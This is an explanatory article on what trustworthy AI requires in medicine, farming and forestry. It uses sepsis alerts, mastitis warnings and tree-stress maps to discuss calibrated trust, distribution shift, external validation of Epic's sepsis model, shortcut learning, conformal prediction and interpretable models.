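# Trustworthy AI in Medicine, Farming and Forestry: What It Requires in Practice

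## What trust and trustworthiness mean in medicine, farming and forestry

Doctors, farmers and foresters now use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that has learned from past cases to make predictions about new ones. The person who receives a prediction often has to decide whether to act on it without being able to check it on the spot. Researchers in trustworthy AI study when acting on a prediction is justified, and what that requires of the software and the people who run it.

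Three invented systems, each close to real ones, illustrate the decision. The *sepsis alert* runs in a hospital's records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Every fifteen minutes the software scores each adult patient from 0 to 100, using vital signs and laboratory results. When the score passes a threshold, a nurse receives an alert and decides whether to call a doctor. The *mastitis warning* helps a dairy farmer detect mastitis, an inflammation of the udder usually caused by bacteria. Sensors in the milking machine measure the yield and the milk's electrical conductivity, and the farmer gets a list of cows to examine at the next milking. The *tree-stress model* analyzes aerial photographs of a managed forest each summer and outlines the crowns that look short of water, so that a forester knows where to walk. Each system has an intended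 use, meaning the task, users, population and setting for which its makers designed and tested it. For instance, the sepsis alert is for adults, and nobody has tested it on newborns.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, what the person then does. The distinction comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates the two because other factors also affect whether a person relies on a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a nurse may follow a sepsis alert she doesn't much trust because she cannot get to the patient to check.

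Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust exists only where there is risk. They add that a person always trusts a system to keep up some particular behaviour, which they call a contract. A farmer can trust the mastitis warning to catch severe cases but not to avoid false alarms, so asking whether the farmer trusts it is incomplete unless the question specifies the behaviour.

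Trustworthiness is the set of properties of a system, and of those who run it, that justify relying on it, whether or not anyone trusts it. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, note that scholars also use the word for how trustworthy a system seems to somebody. This second sense is a problem because a system would become trustworthy as soon as enough people believed in it. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) uses the first, stricter sense and observes that trustworthiness influences trust but does not determine it.

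The definition should include the people who run a system because the settings they choose affect how well it works. Epic Systems sells a real counterpart of the sepsis alert, which 731 US hospitals were using as of August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it across 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Each health system used a version tuned on its own past patients. To catch 60% of septic patients, one needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts, even though both had bought the same product. Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, argue more generally that trustworthiness has to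 extend to every process and actor in a system's life.

Trust and trustworthiness can come apart in both directions, and Lee and See's cases fill the two awkward cells of the table.

| | The system is trustworthy for the task | The system is not trustworthy for the task |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | They use it and benefit. | Overtrust, which leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system in charge for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. |
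| **People do not trust it** | Undertrust, which leads to disuse. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and went without the benefit. | They leave it alone, and its errors do no damage. |

A reassuring interface or a good sales talk can make people trust a system more, but it cannot make the system more trustworthy. More trust helps when the system is trustworthy and does harm when it is not. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) compares two real sepsis systems. In a study of 6,877 septic patients at five hospitals, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed one system's alert within three hours. Staff responses were not randomised, so other differences between the patients may explain part of that gap, but more trust in this system would probably help. The other system, also widely used, caught only 33% of septic patients,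 so more trust in it would teach nurses to take the absence of an alert as a good sign even though the system misses most cases.

The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, so the four cells are a simplification. They also say trust should be specific, so that people trust a particular function and adjust that trust when conditions change, instead of trusting the whole machine permanently.

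Calibrating trust is harder than raising or lowering it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 people on chatbots that answer health questions. Some participants saw only the usual one-line disclaimer, while others went through cards that described specific risks. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment did not score people's decisions, so it leaves open whether they chose any better. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) argues that calibration is a learning problem because users need a rough idea of what a system can do and where it fails. That sounds right, though the paper offers it as the case for a teaching framework rather than as a test result.

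The way researchers measure trust adds to the confusion. They usually count how often people follow the AI and, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes, they have used the same count as evidence of both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. By this measure, the hurried nurse would count as trusting the AI.

### How a model learns, and what a good test score leaves open

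Most of these systems use supervised learning, meaning they learn from examples that people have labelled. *Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI* (Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neural network that separates crops from weeds. People first label a large set of photographs. The network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its guesses are worthless at the start. For each photograph, a formula called the loss measures how far the guess is from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the network has learned to detect lines, curves and combinations of them that distinguish crops from weeds. Its developers then test it on photographs they held back from training.

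Training adjusts the parameters θ to make the loss L(x, y; θ) small on average, where x is a photograph, y is its correct label and the pairs (x, y) come from some population D. The held-back photographs also come from D, so the test score is a fair forecast of performance in use provided that new cases are drawn from D too, each independently of the rest. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

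Even where the condition holds, average accuracy can mislead. At Wong and colleagues' Michigan site, about 41 in every 1,000 encounters in the analysis led to sepsis. A program that never sent an alert would be right about the other 959, so it would be 95.9% accurate while missing every septic patient. The real model, with its threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, flags about 25 of the 41 but also about 163 patients who do not develop sepsis, so its accuracy is only about 82%.

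Researchers therefore report other figures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Wong and colleagues found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the Epic model. Despite these good AUCs, only 13% to 26% of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis.

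The AUC also depends on whether it is calculated per hospital stay or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product, without local tuning, at three hospitals in the Boston area. When each stay counted once, by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86. When predictions were assessed hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, it fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-stay AUC was also lower for patients over 69 (0.75) than for those aged 34 to 69 (0.86). A nurse with calibrated trust would rely on the alert less for a patient over 69, but she could not learn this from the overall AUC. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a model picks up features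 that predict well on average but performs unacceptably badly for certain subgroups.

In other cases, new data do not come from D at all. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes networks that researchers trained in 2021 to detect a viral lung infection on chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-back images, but they relied partly on laterality markers, the signs on an X-ray that show left and right, which happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. That correlation did not hold at new hospitals, where the networks lost about half their performance. The original test could not have revealed this problem because the held-back images contained the same correlation.

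### Why researchers group the three sectors

In *The Next Frontier* (2021), Andreas Holzinger makes the best-developed case for treating the three fields together. He starts from what he calls domains that impact human life, and names agriculture, climate and health. He argues that data in these domains are rarely independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). They are noisy and drift over time, and cleaning them can damage them further. Models that perform well on benchmarks then fail on real cases. In many of these fields, experts also need to know why more than they need the classification itself, because a doctor has to tell a cause from an artefact before treating anyone. Holzinger uses the word "causability" for how far an explanation gives a particular person that causal understanding. Medicine has the further difficulty that the correct answer, or ground truth, cannot always be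 defined. He therefore concludes that robustness and explainability come first among the properties of trustworthy AI.

A year later Holzinger and colleagues, many of them agricultural and forest engineers in Vienna, extended the argument to farming and forestry. They argue that models in these fields are also sensitive to small disturbances, and that a human should be kept in the loop because the prior knowledge of farmers and foresters could make the models more robust.

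Both papers set out a research programme and report no new measurements on this point. The argument also applies to other sectors such as credit scoring, which affects lives, relies on drifting data, and leaves people wanting explanations. Medicine, farming and forestry seem to differ in that their models make predictions about living things, which vary from site to site and from year to year, for practitioners who know their own site well. The spread of results for a single sepsis product across four health systems is consistent with this.

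### What an error does, and how anyone finds out

A missed case of sepsis quickly harms the patient. Wong and colleagues found that correct alerts preceded the onset of sepsis by a median of 1.9 hours at one site and 10.3 hours at another, so staff often learn the outcome within a day. The definition of sepsis is less settled. Wong and colleagues required signs of infection plus a change of at least two points on an organ-failure score, while Tuttle and colleagues required two points on a shortened version of that score. Both teams call their definition Sepsis-3. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) warns that the choice of definition strongly influences measured performance.

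On a dairy farm the cow suffers and the farmer pays. *Machine learning-based clinical mastitis detection in dairy cows* (2025) puts the worldwide losses from mastitis at up to $35 billion a year. Clinical mastitis shows in the milk or the udder, so the farmer can check a warning by hand. Pries, Nankemann and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System*, did this for 102 alerts from a commercial system on nine German farms. Forty of the cows had or developed clinical mastitis and 62 did not. (That is the share of alerts that proved right, which is a different thing from the share of sick cows that the system caught.)

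Mastitis also has a subclinical form with no visible signs. Vets recognise it by the number of body cells in the milk, usually more than 200,000 per millilitre according to *Research on the prediction model of mastitis in dairy cows* (2025). A warning about a cow with a high cell count but no visible signs is therefore correct if mastitis is defined by cell count, but a false alarm if it is defined by visible signs. This is probably one reason why sensitivity ranges from 26% to 98%, and specificity from 40% to 99.8%, among the detectors in the review *Application of precision livestock farming* (2026).

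When the tree-stress model is wrong, the forest's owner suffers first, since they may fell healthy trees or lose sick ones, and the errors can take years to surface. *Functional Traits From Imaging Spectroscopy Inform Patterns of Forest Mortality* (2025), on drought in California's Sierra Nevada, used one set of records that covers only 2012, 2014 and 2016, the years with suitable aerial images. These records measure death by degree, as the percentage of each crown that had died. Small areas of damage are also hard to map. *An AI-ready remote sensing dataset for high-resolution forest disturbance mapping* (2026) reports that damage in Europe's patchy forests often occurs in stands of about 0.05 hectares, which is smaller than one pixel of a satellite map with 30-metre resolution.

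Stress that has not killed a tree is even harder to identify. *Artificial Intelligence Methods in Forest Biotechnology* (2026) describes a greenhouse experiment on four kinds of poplar in which the researchers controlled the watering, so they knew the true level of drought stress. Their best model identified the kind of poplar 99% of the time and the stress level 76% of the time. Researchers don't have that control in a real forest. These forest studies concern trees and images, and give no evidence on what foresters do with a wrong map.

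### Five properties and the EU's seven requirements

Trustworthiness is too broad to test as a whole, so researchers divide it up. Five properties cover most of the technical ground:

- **Robustness** means keeping acceptable performance when inputs or conditions differ from those in training.
- **Explainability** is the capacity to give people reasons for a system's output in a form they can use.
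- **Privacy** sets limits on what others can learn about a person or business from data or from a model trained on it.
- **Security** is resistance to deliberate tampering, intrusion and theft.
- **Safety** is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whatever the cause.

*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) divides trustworthiness differently, joining privacy to security and treating safety as something that underlies all the rest. The list with the most political weight is in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that received more than 500 comments on its draft. The five properties cover only some of the list's seven requirements.

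| EU requirement | What it asks for | Counterpart among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People make informed decisions and supervise the system | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience, accuracy, reliability, a fallback plan | Robustness, security, safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, good data, legitimate access | Privacy |
| Transparency | Traceable decisions, suitable explanations, openness about limits | Explainability, in part |
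| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for all | None |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, regard for other living beings | None |
| Accountability | Clear responsibility, audits, redress | None |

Human oversight is missing from the five because it describes an arrangement around the system. The other gaps are more serious. A sepsis alert could do well on all five when results are averaged across patients and still be unfair, because it serves patients over 69 worse than younger ones. Accountability concerns who answers for a cow that the mastitis warning missed, whether that is the farmer who trusted it, the company that sold it, or nobody. The requirement on societal and environmental well-being is more obviously relevant to farming and forestry than to a hospital ward, since the cow and the forest are among the living beings it mentions.

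## Robustness when conditions differ from the training data

*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) surveys 380 papers and finds that researchers use the word "robustness" in several senses. It separates robustness to inputs that an attacker has altered, a security problem, from robustness to natural changes such as noise in a dim photograph. Natural changes are more likely in everyday use.

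The average loss over the training population D, which training tries to make small, is called the expected loss:

R_D(θ) = E_(x,y)~D [L(x, y; θ)]

In use, each input x and its correct answer y come from another population D′, and the loss users experience is R_D′(θ). The parameters θ are the same in both formulas, so any gap between the two losses comes from the difference between D and D′, which statisticians call a distribution shift.

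### Three kinds of shift

The probability of an input x occurring with an outcome y can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), where P(y | x) is the probability of y given x. Each kind of shift changes a different factor. The examples below use the three invented systems.

| What changes | Sepsis alert | Mastitis warning | Tree-stress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(x) | The hospital opens a cancer ward, whose patients have unusual blood counts | The farmer buys young cows that give less milk than the training herds | The survey moves to steep land with more shadow |
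| How common the condition is, P(y) | Sepsis becomes more common in a bad winter | Cleaner bedding makes mastitis rarer | A drought leaves many more crowns short of water |
| The relation between input and outcome, P(y given x) | Doctors start ordering antibiotics earlier, so an order is weaker evidence of sepsis | A new milking schedule alters the conductivity of healthy cows' milk | A fungus gives well-watered crowns the colour of thirsty ones |

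A change in the inputs harms a model's performance even when the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same, because the model has learned that relation well only where it had examples. Sometimes the change is just a missing reading. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) gives the example of an activity tracker trained on data from two motion sensors, which can lose much of its accuracy when one switches off to save power.

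The relation between a model's inputs and the outcome also changes when people redefine the outcome. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, and 1.2%, 2.9% or 2.0% of encounters counted as sepsis.

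Real shifts usually mix the three kinds. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model around the arrival of COVID-19. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a health system's first case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

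### Prevalence and the meaning of an alarm

A change in prevalence can make a test's alarms less reliable even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, in a herd of 1,000 cows of which 20% have mastitis, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 180 of the 200 sick cows and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 180 of its 260 alarms (69%) would be correct. If only 2% of the cows were sick, the same test would flag 18 of the 20 sick cows and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 18 of its 116 alarms (15.5%) would be correct.

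The general formula for the share of alarms that are right, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)),

where π is the prevalence. The AUC does not contain π, so it can point the wrong way when a buyer compares sites. In the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, the Epic model had a higher AUC at MetroHealth in Cleveland (0.92) than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85). Yet with both thresholds set to catch 60% of septic patients, 20% of the flagged encounters in Cleveland involved sepsis, against 26% in Oregon. Sepsis was less than a third as common in Cleveland.

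### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the cases it gives a 20% probability turn out to be positive. A change in prevalence makes the probabilities wrong, but if nothing else has changed, arithmetic can correct them. The correction converts the old probability to odds, multiplies by the new prevalence odds and divides by the old prevalence odds. In the mastitis example, a flagged cow in the first herd has odds of 180 to 80, or 2.25. The prevalence odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.0204, so her odds fall to 0.184, a probability of 15.5%. The farmer needs to know the new prevalence, and the correction fails if the relation between signs and disease has also changed.

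Many scores that look like probabilities are not. Dutta and colleagues point out that an Epic score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. They rescaled the scores to a 0–1 range and calculated the calibration error, which summarizes the gap between predicted and observed risk. Under the sepsis definition used to train the model, the error was 0.05, or five percentage points, which is large given that only 2.9% of those encounters involved sepsis. A low calibration error is also not enough to make a model useful, since a program that gave every patient a risk of 2.9% would have no calibration error but would be useless to a nurse.

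### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

External validation means testing a model on data from places or times not used to build it. The best-known case in medicine is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of 2,552 septic patients, or 67%. Only 183 of the septic patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

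Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. The company disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Part of the gap between the results therefore comes from different definitions of sepsis rather than from different patients.

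Later work confirmed the low figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, with far more variation between sites than chance would produce. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

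Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems. The old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, the new one had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, and performance improved at every site. All four health systems had tuned the new version locally, but Epic had also changed the algorithm, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each. The figures leave out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, because the new model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of septic encounters, depending on the site. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

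### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't reliably linked to the condition, such as the left and right markers on chest X-rays. Wong and colleagues identify a possible shortcut in the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so the alert can be accurate without giving her any new information.

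Researchers can test whether the second version has the same weakness by looking only at predictions made before doctors acted. Dutta and colleagues found that AUC did not fall when they kept only predictions made before antibiotic or blood-culture orders, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues moved the moment of onset forward to the earliest of these three orders and found that AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The methods differ enough that both results could be right.

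PlantVillage is a public collection of 54,306 leaf photographs, mostly of single leaves on plain backgrounds. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained a network on it to identify the crop and the disease (*Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, 2016). The network was 99.35% accurate on held-back PlantVillage images, but only 31.4% accurate on 121 photographs from other online sources. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (2022) trained a model on just eight background pixels from each image. The model's success showed that the background alone carries information about the label. *TinyCNN* (2026) used heat maps of the image regions that influence a prediction, and found that when accuracy collapses on field photographs, those regions have shifted from the leaf to the background.

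Removing the background does not solve the problem. The network that Mohanty and colleagues tested on the 121 photographs had been trained on images with the background already cut out. Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi (2025), in *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples*, report that background removal helped only a little in a large collection of field images, presumably because leaves from one field share a variety, a camera and a typical look of the disease. A useful check, proposed in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (2026), is to test each model on the whole image, on the leaf alone and on the background alone. A high score on the background alone shows that the model is using the background as a shortcut.

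### From laboratory photographs to the field

Ten years after Mohanty and colleagues' study, newer models trained only on laboratory photographs still lose most of their accuracy on field photographs. In *AgriPath*, Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) compared seven models on 65 combinations of crop and disease. They scored each model from 0 to 100 by its average F1 across the combinations, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are right. When trained only on laboratory photographs, two convolutional networks, the traditional design for image recognition, scored about 97 on laboratory photographs and between 4 and 6 on field photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes in images and writes text, fell from 94 to 25. The benchmark probably exaggerates the drop, because some diseases appear mostly in one kind of photograph and a laboratory-trained model may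 have had few examples of them.

Qwen2.5-VL dates from 2025 and is small by current standards, so stronger models may be more robust. Pre-training on huge collections of images and text seems to help, though it doesn't replace training on the task. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, as promising even without training on plant disease. In the *AgriPath* tests, however, CLIP scored 14 without such training and 91 with it.

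Models trained on images from one real field are also less accurate in another. Nogami and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of more than 220,000 field images, in which F1 scores were 98 to 99.5 when training and test images came from the same field and 50 to 88 when they did not. *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (2026) trained 14 networks on public images and tested them on 180 photographs from a commercial orchard. Twelve did worse there, and the average drop in F1 was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Multimodal Deep Learning and Foundation Models*, a review, recommends testing across locations, seasons, crop varieties and cameras, which randomly splitting one image collection into training and test sets does not do.

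### Forest maps in new regions

Nearby trees tend to be alike, so a forest map can seem more accurate than it is if developers split their plots at random, because a test plot may lie next to a training plot. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore assigns whole tiles, about 11 kilometres across at the equator, to either training or testing and leaves a buffer between them. Researchers disagree about how strictly to separate the two sets. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) accepts that random splits of clustered plots overstate accuracy considerably, but says that splitting by location can understate it, and argues for matching the test to the area the map has to cover.

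When researchers test models in new regions, the largest errors occur in tall forest. *Sub-Meter Canopy Height Synthesis from Sentinel-2 via Anchored Residual Flow* (2026) applied a model trained in the United States to Norway, British Columbia and New Zealand without adapting it. In New Zealand's native rainforest, where the average height on the test tiles was 11 to 25 metres, the average error was 7.8 to 14.5 metres. The model placed clearings and roads correctly but greatly underestimated the height of the tallest trees. The test used only four tiles per region, which is too few for a proper estimate of the error.

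*Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026) found the same bias in its own map at three Brazilian sites outside the training data, and a stronger one in a global map from Meta and the World Resources Institute. The paper's map also overestimated short trees. However, at two sites the laser measurements used as the reference were seven and nine years older than the map, and the trees had grown since. A regional map may do better within its own region. *Wall-to-Wall Amazon Forest Height Mapping* (2025) reports that its map has an average error of 3.68 metres and outperforms global maps within the Amazon.

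*Comparing remote sensing-based forest biomass mapping approaches using new forest inventory plots* (2024) reports tests of two pairs of models in parts of China outside their training regions. The models explained about 76% of the variation in biomass in an area 90 kilometres from the training region, and about 55% in another area, 450 kilometres from its training region. The paper describes accuracy as high in both areas. However, the reference values were satellite estimates of the same kind the models had learned from, so the tests would not reveal an error in those estimates.

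### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction shows the user how uncertain a single output is by replacing one answer with a set of answers and a stated error rate. Suppose the tree-stress model gives each crown a probability of being healthy, mildly stressed or severely stressed. A forester visits 99 crowns not used in training and records the true state of each. The developer scores each crown as 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true state, so a higher score means a worse prediction. She takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.8. For each new crown, the system lists every state with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. One crown might get "healthy" alone and another "healthy or mildly stressed".

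At least 90% of these sets will contain the true state. If the new crown comes from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. In general, with n checked cases and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This holds however good or poor the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets.

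The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the checked ones. In a forest of unfamiliar species, the model might make larger errors. If 30% of crowns there score above 0.8, the sets will be wrong 30% of the time, even though the stated error rate is still 10%. Checking another 99 crowns in the new forest would restore the guarantee.

Conformal sets have an advantage over the disagreement among a random forest's decision trees, which forest mappers often use to measure uncertainty. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* notes that this disagreement does not capture the true uncertainty of a prediction. The trees are all trained on the same data, so they can agree on a wrong prediction.

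The promised 90% is also only an average over all crowns. If nine crowns in ten belong to a common species and the sets are right for 94% of them, the sets can be right for only 54% of the crowns of a rarer species and still reach 90% overall.

### Performance across subgroups

Averages hide similar differences between groups of hospital patients. The AUC of 0.89 that Dutta and colleagues found under the Sepsis-3 definition covers all encounters, and 68% of these were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Few such patients have sepsis, and the model can easily rank them as low risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where patients are sickest.

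The AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. Wong and colleagues also found no large differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what the frequency of sepsis in each group would explain. But these audits define sepsis as requiring that staff ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they count a septic patient whom nobody treated as not having sepsis. If staff overlook sepsis more often in one group, the audits will not reveal it.

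Race is also a poor stand-in for skin tone, which matters most when the input is a photograph. Inflammation that looks red on pale skin often looks brown or purple on dark skin, so if a model was trained mostly on pale skin, photographs of every darker-skinned patient will differ from most of its training data.

Evidence on farm size is scarce, but Nogami and colleagues report results by crop and disease, which vary widely. Before any adaptation, their network scored 95 for powdery mildew on tomatoes and below 2 for bacterial spot on cucumbers. A grower who knew only the crop's average would not expect either figure.

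### Remedies and their measured gains

The table gives results from before and after each remedy. The figures come from different tests, so they do not rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add field photographs to laboratory ones (Mooraj and colleagues) | F1 in the field, convolutional networks | 4 to 6 | 70 to 75 |
| The same | F1 in the field, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25 | 78 |
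| Ten labelled local photographs per disease (Nogami and colleagues) | F1 in new fields: cucumber, tomato, eggplant | 48, 62, 76 | 77, 78, 85 |
| Redesign plus local tuning (Wong and colleagues) | AUC for sepsis at four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

More varied data produced the largest gain, but not every kind of variety helps. In the *AgriPath* tests, four of the seven models did better in the field when trained on field photographs alone than when trained on both field and laboratory photographs.

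Augmentation adds variety to the training data by rotating or recolouring existing images or by generating new ones. *GreenAid* cites a study in which generated images raised accuracy on field photographs from 55% to 76%. Nogami and colleagues caution that generated images can only be as diverse as the data the generator was trained on.

Domain adaptation adjusts a model to a new setting. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) lists several methods that need no new labels, such as self-training, in which the model is trained on its own predictions for the new images as if they were correct. Those predictions are least reliable when the new images differ greatly from the training data, which is when adaptation is most needed.

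A few labels from the new setting avoid this difficulty. Nogami and colleagues train their network to place images of the same disease close together, drawing 70% of the comparison images from the few local ones, ten per disease. Retraining only the network's last layer on the same local images achieved much of the gain, with scores of 68, 77 and 84.5 for the three crops. In the peach orchard, by contrast, retraining only the last part of the network was almost never enough, and the researchers had to retrain the whole network.

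Less evidence supports expert knowledge, the remedy that Holzinger recommends. Mohanty and colleagues provide a modest example. Growers know which crop they planted, and when the researchers gave the network that information, its accuracy on the 121 online photographs rose from 31% to 48%. Some of the increase comes from having fewer answers to choose from, which also makes guessing much easier.

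Local tuning may be hardest for the places that most need it. Dutta and colleagues' health system trained its sepsis model on about 250,000 encounters, while its two smallest hospitals together recorded 102 sepsis cases during the five-and-a-half-month study. A small hospital can borrow data from larger ones in the same system, but the model will then be fitted mainly to the larger hospitals' patients. Ten photographs per disease are much easier to collect, but a farm cannot photograph a disease it has never had.

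## Explanations and what they show

A model that has passed external validation will still be wrong about some cows and patients, and the user usually can't tell which ones. An explanation should help by giving reasons for the output. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, and useful if it helps the user make a better decision, such as rejecting a false alarm.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without being useful, and vice versa. A printout of a neural network's millions of parameters would be perfectly faithful, but no farmer could use it. A short text on the signs of mastitis, attached to every warning, might help the farmer examine the cow even though it has nothing to do with how the software flagged her.

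### Interpretable models

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because a person can follow the model itself. Della Vedova and Wahde (2024), in *Naturalness Indicators of Forests in Southern Sweden*, built several such models to assess how little humans have disturbed a forest. This matters to landowners because an authority may bar them from logging a forest it considers natural.

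The method starts with a laser survey that measures canopy height for every square metre. Software then calculates eight features of each forest, including the number of treetops per hectare and their average height, and a simple model uses these to classify the forest. One version, a logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability, so the owner can see exactly how much each feature contributed.

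On 16,516 test areas, each of the three types of model was right about 90% of the time. Always answering "not natural" would have been right 61% of the time. The two linear models were still right in 88% to 89% of cases when they used only treetop density and average treetop height. A single rule that classifies a forest as natural if it has fewer than about 214 treetops per hectare was right for 86% of a separate set of areas.

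An owner who disagrees can count the treetops, or argue that their density is a poor measure of naturalness. Both are easier than challenging a neural network's classification. But the forests labelled as less natural include ones harvested in the 1990s, which are easy to recognise by their height, so accuracy may be lower for older managed stands, where owners have more reason to object. The study also didn't include a neural network trained on the same data, so it doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, the simpler method loses.

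### Shapley values

Many models are too complex to follow, so developers explain their outputs afterwards, with what researchers call post hoc explanations. One common type, feature attribution, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The best-known method borrows a formula from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_(S ⊆ N∖{i}) [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

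where N is the set of all n features, S is any subset that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when it knows only the features in S. To calculate v(S), software usually fills in the unknown features with values from other cases.

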